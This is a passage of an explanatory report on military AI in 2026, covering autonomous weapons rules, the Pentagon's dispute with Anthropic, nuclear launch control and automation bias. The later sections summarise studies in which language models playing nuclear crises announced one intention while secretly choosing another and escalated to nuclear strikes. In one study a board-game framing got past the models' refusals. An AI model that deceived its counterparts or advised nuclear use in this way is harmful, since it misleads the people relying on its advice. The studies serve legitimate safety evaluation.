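Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the rest. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about which weapons the directive has affected. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, but they have said the country may be compelled to if its competitors do. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) states that some weapons can already run fully autonomously and that only policy keeps them semi-autonomous. Handing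 decisions to those weapons would therefore require only a change of policy.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over who sets those rules. In July 2025 the department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

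That month American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation that reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and that officials began to worry the company might try to limit that use. Anthropic was willing to adapt its policies for the Pentagon but insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

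The Pentagon had a good argument about authority. If a company can choose which lawful missions its software supports, its executives gain a say in military operations that no voter gave them. An officer under attack also can't wait for a supplier's permission, especially with only 90 seconds to respond, as in Emil Michael's example of a hypersonic missile.

Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons. A manufacturer that knows its product fails at a task has good reason not to sell it for that task, even if the customer has the right to decide how to fight.

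The missile example is a poor test of this disagreement. Guns and missile batteries already fire automatically without a language model, and a supervised weapon protecting a base wouldn't even need the Pentagon's senior review. (A shield for the whole country might, because the exemption covers only local defence.)

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic went to court on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but an appeals court denied it a stay on 8 April. The Congressional Research Service says that denial undid the injunction. By the start of October an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

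As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar language model in autonomous weapons. But it was prepared to lose a supplier whose model it used widely on classified work rather than accept a contract that ruled out such use. That is hard to explain if it had firmly decided never to use language models this way.

### When silence means yes

The same month, the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine for choosing targets without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in June in a report carried by NDTV. In a new chapter on the future, military planners contrast today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They add that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

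The difference between initiating and monitoring is largely what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose software spots a rocket launcher in a valley. With a human in the loop, the software shows an officer the picture, and no attack takes place until the officer orders one. If the AI initiates the action, it might assign an aircraft and start the attack, which would then go ahead if the officer was too busy or confused to object in time.

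When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official answered that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the planners were writing about the future. But it also means that "always" is not a promise. The statement leaves open which decisions are critical. A ship's gun on automatic does select targets, so the claim about targets can be true only if the software in such guns doesn't count as AI.

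The planners warned against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. They wrote that relying on it exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but they didn't provide any. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and most new autonomous weapons would still need senior approval under Directive 3000.09. A chapter about the future is weak evidence of what the armed forces will do, but it does show that some professional officers are willing to consider such a handover.

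### Ninety days to rewrite the directive

On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. The revised policy must respect the chain of command, and AI systems must be reliable and controllable. A system counts as controllable if it can be monitored and corrected, so a human on the loop could satisfy that requirement.

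The memorandum also addressed Michael's complaint by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. These rules make it unlikely that a supplier's ethical objections will do much to limit how the military uses AI.

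Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would keep autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and wanted answers by 26 June. He worried that an enemy could manipulate hastily introduced systems to cause an accident that would lead the host country to restrict American access to its bases.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. By law, the secretary must tell Congress's defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, but a change could be reported to them without being published. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to American policy.

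Pentagon AI projects don't always follow the department's principles for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements didn't align with those principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

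Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules. But the division that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February, which makes it harder to believe that careful reviews will keep pace with hundreds of new systems.

### The Senate's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put some of these rules into law. On 10 June it finished its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or stop it. The weapon would need a fail-safe return to manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.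 The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

These requirements would make it easier to tell whether a person was really in control. A record of how the weapon chose its target would let investigators check whether it attacked what its commander intended, and the register would show whether one unit's accident was part of a pattern. However, the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, and a proposed cut would reduce its budget by two thirds.

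The draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed that would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language. So leading members of both parties wanted more autonomous weapons as well as closer supervision of them.

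Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and it is unclear whether the final version will include the rules on autonomy. If it does, they could conflict with the main military reason for autonomy, which is to keep a weapon useful when its operator can't communicate with it. A drone searching for targets beyond radio range may have a working stop button, but its operator couldn't use it.

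### A command for drones

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer would lead. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Hegseth set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare for the command.

According to an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the command "remains a concept" for now. The president can create a command without a new law, but the special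 powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants may need one.

The Senate's draft would authorise a similar command, but the House had not proposed one. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in early December that support for the command in the bill was shaky. According to the memo, though, Hegseth can delegate whatever authority he already has.

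Creating this command would not by itself take any decision away from people. Most military drones still have human pilots, and a headquarters that buys a million of them may leave every choice of target to an operator. But the command would give some officers a personal stake in autonomous weapons. Hegseth wants career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters", whose promotions would depend on these weapons doing well. The army has also issued plans to speed up the introduction of autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires", which would include artillery and rockets, by the 2028 financial year.

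### Drones that lose their signal

Hegseth presented the command as a response to the war in Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of that war. People still do most of the work. A single attack by a small drone with a camera typically takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to strike.

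The drone's weak point is its radio link to the pilot, which electronic jamming, a hill or the curve of the earth can break. Both armies therefore have a strong reason to let the drone finish the attack alone. In the simplest version, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. The software then keeps the vehicle in the camera's view and steers the drone into it, even if the signal is lost.

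Under Directive 3000.09, this drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. A guided missile that follows a target after launch works similarly. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside the vehicle. The same is true of an artillery shell in flight, so only a modest part of the decision has passed to the machine.

Letting the drone search for its own target is a much larger step. The pilot might send it towards a road behind enemy lines with instructions to attack any military lorry. The drone would then have to tell military lorries from civilian ones and decide whether to attack, with nobody watching. CSIS says automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine, but describes these as narrow functions. When software points out a lorry to a pilot, the pilot still decides whether to attack, so routine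 target recognition isn't evidence that Ukrainian drones routinely choose their own targets.

Russia may already be using a drone that chooses its own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia's V2U can search for and select targets by itself. CSIS says at one point that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish, although Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements could be true if the first uses a stricter standard. A drone that needs a person to plan its route could still pick its own target at the end, which would be enough to make it an autonomous weapon. It is not publicly known how often the V2U picks its own targets, or how often it picks the right ones.

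CSIS thinks people pay too much attention to individual drones and too little to the software that coordinates them. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone and hundreds of thousands of drones a month. It coordinates them with software called Delta, which combines video, satellite images and reports from civilians, and keeps drones out of one another's way. As such software improves, it could also choose the targets and assign a drone to each. Every drone might still have a human pilot, but the pilot would simply attack the target the software assigned. CSIS therefore wants Directive 3000.09 to treat the coordinating software as a weapon if it can select and attack targets without an operator.

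This proposal is sensible, because a rule that covers only the drone would miss a decision made elsewhere. CSIS expects software to make such choices soon without a person in the loop, but in the current attacks it describes, a commander still gives the order.

### What China and Russia say

China's official position sounds stricter than America's, but it may rule out very little. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The paper describes an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, works without human control throughout its mission, can't be switched off, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features. If the ban covers only such weapons, China could support it and still build a drone that chooses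 its own targets, provided that someone could turn it off.

There is less evidence about what China does. It bought the Harpy from Israel in the 1990s, so it has long had a weapon that picks its own target within an area. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no battlefield record to compare with its statements. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that security experts from China and the United States have called for limits on military AI.

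Russia's stated policy is closer to its practice. Russia argues that existing law is enough and opposes new binding rules, while its forces test increasingly autonomous drones in combat. So none of the three countries has a public policy that would keep machines from choosing targets, though their stated reasons differ.

### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. At talks in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument. The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons existing humanitarian law prohibits and which it allows states to regulate.

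The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. Most countries wanted them to be, but the United States and Russia did not, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument. All 128 parties have to agree before the convention can adopt anything. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising the Guardian, says an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections to a stronger mandate.

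Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross thought governments had missed an opportunity. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

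Even the Red Cross isn't asking for a complete ban. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the others. Those rules could allow a gun that shoots down missiles, but not a drone that hunts for soldiers. Two years is also a long time in this war, because both sides change their drones every few months. And a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

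### Who decides what

The table shows who makes each kind of decision, based on the available public evidence. "Absent" means nobody can approve or stop the individual attack, even if a person sent the weapon.

| Military task | The person's part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down missiles aimed at a ship or base | Approves or monitors, depending on the setting | The Phalanx gun since 1980; the exemption in Directive 3000.09 |
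| Stopping a rocket just before it hits a tank | Absent for the individual shot | Launchers that react in a fraction of a second |
| Attacking radars within an area | Absent once the weapon is searching | Israel's Harpy |
| Attacking a vehicle that a drone pilot has marked | Approves the target, then absent if the link breaks | Semi-autonomous guidance, as the directive defines it |
| Searching for vehicles or people and attacking them | Probably absent in some Russian attacks | Reports on the V2U, which conflict about how autonomous it is |
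| Choosing targets for American strikes | Approves, by the official account | The Pentagon's statement to Bloomberg; the April doctrine foresees a shift to monitoring |
| Coordinating large numbers of drones | Decides with the help of software | CSIS on Delta |
| Setting the aims and limits of an operation | Decides | The April doctrine, which keeps commanders responsible |

The official account of American strikes shows that a person approves them but not how carefully, and the 2026 strikes on Iran have raised doubts about the care taken.

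The claim that machines will never decide when to fire is false. The narrower claim that they will never choose which people to attack is very doubtful. The evidence on the V2U isn't conclusive, but the technology exists, armies that use it have an advantage when signals are jammed, and the largest military powers have refused to rule it out.

The claim about command still holds. In each of these cases people chose the enemy, set the area and decided what the operation was for. There is no public record of a force in which software decided for days at a time whom to attack and what losses to accept, with commanders unable to overrule it. People's formal authority looks even more secure, because Trump's June memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", so an AI system can't be part of it under current American policy.

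That claim is well supported for 2026, but the word "never" is not. Commanders can widen the limits they set while formally remaining in command. An officer who now lets a drone operate for an hour along a stretch of road could one day let a thousand drones operate for a month across a province.

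## Will the decision to launch nuclear weapons stay with people?

In the *Terminator* films, people give Skynet control of nuclear weapons. Real governments have promised more about the decision to launch them than about any other military use of AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of that decision. No government has announced that it will let software order a nuclear strike, so the claim that people will keep command is better supported here than on the battlefield. But most of the promises cover only the decision to launch, not the events that lead up to it.

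### From a warning to a launch

Russian land-based missiles would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and missiles from a submarine near the coast perhaps 10 to 15 minutes. The American procedure for responding has four steps:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rockets, and radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. Officers judge whether the attack is real.
2. Senior commanders brief the president on the attack and on possible responses, which planners have prepared in advance.
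3. The president decides whether to strike back and how, and uses a code to prove who is giving the order. Nobody else has to agree.
4. Crews in submarines, bombers and missile bunkers check that the order is genuine and carry it out.

The president might have less than ten minutes for the third step.

AI could be used at any of these steps. The United States is modernising the computers and communications behind them, at an estimated cost of $154 billion over ten years. Drawing on unclassified sources, Klare (2026) concludes in *AI Goes to War* that AI will calculate the paths of enemy missiles, help interceptors hit them, and draw up possible responses, from a limited strike to full retaliation. Software could also choose the response itself at the third step, or replace the crews at the fourth, as in the film *WarGames*.

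Suppose one program reports 200 incoming missiles when there are none, and another gives the president three options, all nuclear strikes. The president still makes the decision, but has only six minutes and no other information. Automation bias would make the advice even harder to reject.

### What the promises cover

| Promise | What should stay under human control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use | Policy that a later president can replace |
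| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A statement after a meeting, with no means of checking it |
| US defence act, December 2024 | Carrying out the president's decisions | A statement of policy in law, saying what "should" happen |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not binding |
| Senate committee's draft, June 2026 | Any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Would bind the Pentagon if Congress passed it |

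Biden and Xi's statement was the first of its kind between the American and Chinese leaders. It covers only the third step, so both countries remain free to use AI in the first two. The 2022 review is broader because it also covers actions that inform the president, though the government decides which of those actions are critical.

The Senate text would be the firmest American rule. It is part of the same unfinished defence bill that would require closer supervision of autonomous weapons, and it would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The Arms Control Association points out that the Senate text would not stop the Pentagon from using AI to choose nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit that. The Senate ban would also not cover software that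 only reports an attack.

The UN resolution reaches further, but every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, on 1 December 2025. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

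States that promise human control have voted against a demand for it. One likely reason is that the demand covers whole systems, while their promises mostly concern the decision to launch. Nuclear powers also dislike letting other countries set rules for their arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes an American complaint that a companion resolution, on military AI in general, could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

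After declining to support the resolution, India still told a UN committee in October 2026 that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Mexico wants the same rule for all weapons of mass destruction, La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026) reports.

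On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned about AI in both early-warning systems and command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). The countries most willing to promise human control at every stage, from early warning to command, therefore have no nuclear weapons themselves.

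### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported it as a false alarm. He thought the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radars had detected nothing. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

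Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. But it was a dangerous time for a mistake. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it can be right to doubt a computer that is nearly always correct. If *a* is the chance of a real attack on a given night, *f* is the chance of a false alarm, and the system never misses an attack, the probability that an alarm is real is *a*/(*a* + *f*). With *a* at 1 in a million and *f* at 1 in 10,000, the probability is about 1%. If a second, independent system with the same error rate also reports an attack, the chance that both give a false alarm is 1 in 100 million, and the probability that the attack is real rises to about 99%.

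Petrov was therefore wise to give weight to the silent radars. But if political tension raises *a* to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm is 91% likely to be real. The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand, which no satellite can measure. Better AI could make the system safer by reducing *f*. But using one AI program to interpret both satellite and radar data could undo that gain, because the same flaw might then produce both alarms.

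Petrov's case doesn't quite prove that machines must never make this judgement, although people often cite it as proof. A program that reported an attack only after radar had confirmed it would also have got the right answer. But somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand, whereas Petrov could work out what was suspicious on the night. He later put his confidence at about 50%, and thought that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack.

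### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also worried about the opposite failure, an attack that killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. To guard against this, it built Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and which Western writers call the Dead Hand. By most accounts, Soviet leaders would activate the system during a crisis. Sensors would then check for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while the system tested whether it could still reach military headquarters. If there had been explosions and it could not reach headquarters, a few officers in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the nuclear missiles below.

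The journalist David Hoffman writes in his history *The Dead Hand* that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation and rejected it. This is probably the best historical evidence that people will keep the decision to launch. A government that expected to lose its whole leadership in minutes had an unusually strong reason to automate retaliation, and it still kept a human crew.

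However, the crew had little freedom to decide. Cut off from their commanders, the officers would have known little beyond what the system told them, and they had trained to launch in those conditions. They could have refused, but Perimeter would have been of little use to the government if it had expected them to refuse.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made war less likely because a leader who was sure of retaliation could wait out an uncertain warning instead of launching at once. And since Perimeter required actual explosions, sunlight on clouds could not have set it off. The argument is reasonable, but it works best if the enemy knows about the system, and the Soviet Union kept it secret. The public learned of it only in the 1990s. Because such systems can be kept secret, the absence of any publicly known automatic launch system today is weaker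 evidence than it seems that none exists. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, and its present design is secret.

North Korea has come closest to promising an automatic response. Under a law it passed in 2022, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law doesn't mention software, so this may only mean that officers have standing orders to fire.

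### A proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a system more automatic than Perimeter. In "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", published in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, they argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. They suggested that the United States might need an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces".

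Under their plan, people would still choose the responses, but they would do so before the attack. This resembles the commander who sets a threshold once and lets software fire at every convoy above it. The drawback is also the same, in that the president would have to foresee the circumstances. Someone planning in 1983 for "five missiles detected by satellite" might well have chosen the wrong response.

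Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea the following month. He said nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to use AI, and called the order to launch the ultimate human decision. Other critics objected that software could hardly learn to recognise a nuclear missile attack when there has never been one. Simulated attacks can provide some training data, but their designers have to guess what a real one would look like.

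The United States also has less need for speed than the proposal assumes. It keeps missile submarines at sea that an attacker can't reliably find, and they could retaliate hours or days after an attack. They would still need an order from someone with authority. Perimeter addressed the same problem, but the United States handles it with aircraft from which officers can relay a launch order. Lowther and McGiffin were right that new weapons shorten the time for a decision, but it is safer to make retaliation possible without a quick decision than to speed up the decision. A country without reliable submarines would find it harder to do this, and might be more tempted by automation.

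### Language models in a simulated crisis

Language models are more likely to affect nuclear decisions by advising on them than by taking them over. Klare writes that Emil Michael asked Dario Amodei during the contract talks whether Anthropic would oppose using Claude in nuclear operations, and that Amodei reportedly said no. How models behave in a crisis therefore matters even if every government keeps its promise to leave launch decisions to people.

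Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Each side could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores Payne used to rank them.

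The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use on or near the battlefield, and strategic ones for use against the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or other signals | Use of tactical weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
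| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the last column, Gemini's 7% is a single game, in which it chose all-out war by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Payne had included a small chance of accidents, in which the game replaced a model's action with a more extreme one. This happened twice to GPT-5.2, but it had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

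GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all the games with one. Payne acknowledges that the two kinds of game also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. The mildest action any of them chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. They may also have been playing to win, since every match had a winner and losing an imaginary country did a model no harm.

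### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues used single questions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis that might escalate. For each of these, a model had to recommend one of five courses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

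Each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of its answers on escalation. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

These rates look much lower than Payne's, partly because a long game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. A model that used one on 5% of its turns would do so at least once in 54% of games lasting 15 turns. Low rates for single answers are therefore not very reassuring if a crisis requires dozens of decisions.

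More worryingly, all five answers were the same for only 43% of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options changed between runs. A president who consulted such a model could get a different recommendation by asking again. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That may be sensible, since North Korea has fewer conventional options than the United States, but the benchmark has no correct answers to check it against.

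### The same question in Japanese

The language of the question can also matter. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models one decision in a game between two invented countries. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons. Launching them would guarantee victory with no risk of retaliation, and the instructions didn't mention civilians or ethics.

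When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side would otherwise lose, the language made little difference, with rates of 97% in English and 90% in Japanese. In Japanese, the model often mentioned moral costs that weren't in the instructions. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may have shaped the model's associations, but nobody has inspected the training data.

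Asking in Japanese does not reliably prevent a launch. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese than in English when it was already winning, but in French and Portuguese its rate rose from 53% to 100%. Telling Claude Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English, a harmless-looking instruction, raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese about the same English text produced a rate of 37%.

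Nobody can predict from these experiments what a model would do with real weapons. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike, so the launch rates come from a setting that removed some of the models' restraint. Newer models may also behave differently. People use nuclear weapons in games too, although no leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945. The political scientist Paul Bracken describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that included the defence secretary and ended in an all-out nuclear exchange.

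The experiments show that a model trained to be helpful and harmless will not always advise caution, and that its advice can change with a deadline, a language or a second attempt. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating questions, shuffling the answers and varying the countries when testing a model. A military that did this could at least find out which recommendations were stable, although a stable recommendation can still be wrong. Neither the statement by Biden and Xi nor the Senate's draft ban would require such tests, because both cover only who makes the decision, not who advises on it.

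## Is a person who approves a machine's advice in control?

Approving a machine's advice can involve an afternoon's investigation or just a tap on a screen, so requiring a person's approval doesn't settle whether that person is in control. Yet governments often answer worries about military AI by promising that a person will approve every important decision. Many of their critics ask for the same thing, and both sides treat having a human in the loop as enough.

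Suppose an officer's software identifies a building as a missile store. To control what happens next, the officer needs time to investigate and some information that doesn't come from the software, such as a recent photograph. The officer also needs enough knowledge to notice when the advice looks wrong, and the freedom to reject it without ruining their career. An officer who lacks any of these may still have formal authority while the software in effect determines the choice.

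### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice because it came from a machine, so the freedom to refuse isn't always a safeguard. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

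People can get worse at checking software as it improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 500 good recommendations has little reason to check the next one carefully.

Suppose a system gets 10 of every 100 targets wrong and its reviewers catch half of the mistakes, so 5 get through. An improved version gets only 2 wrong, but the reviewers have become less careful and catch only one mistake in ten, so on average 1.8 get through. The improved system is safer, even though its reviewers now contribute almost nothing. An army could reasonably prefer it, but could hardly claim that the reviewers were in control.

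### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to such advice in a military task. The study surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only city dwellers.

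Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their minds. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and the survey described its source as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

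Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background changed their answer about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

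These differences are modest, and changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with more background in AI were better at telling when to take the advice, with accuracy rising from around 50% to nearly 70%.

Participants also had little skill at the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing between two answers. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have little reason to doubt a machine's identification, so the results may not apply to trained observers.

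### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, and the public did so in 9%. Those percentages also count rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

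The cadets also paid attention to the quality of the advice. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this probably exaggerates their distrust. They say the analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. However, they count 516 rounds for cadets, which is almost exactly the number of *all* easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and about 44% of those included AI advice). Many of the supposed rejections may therefore come from cadets who already had the right answer and kept it.

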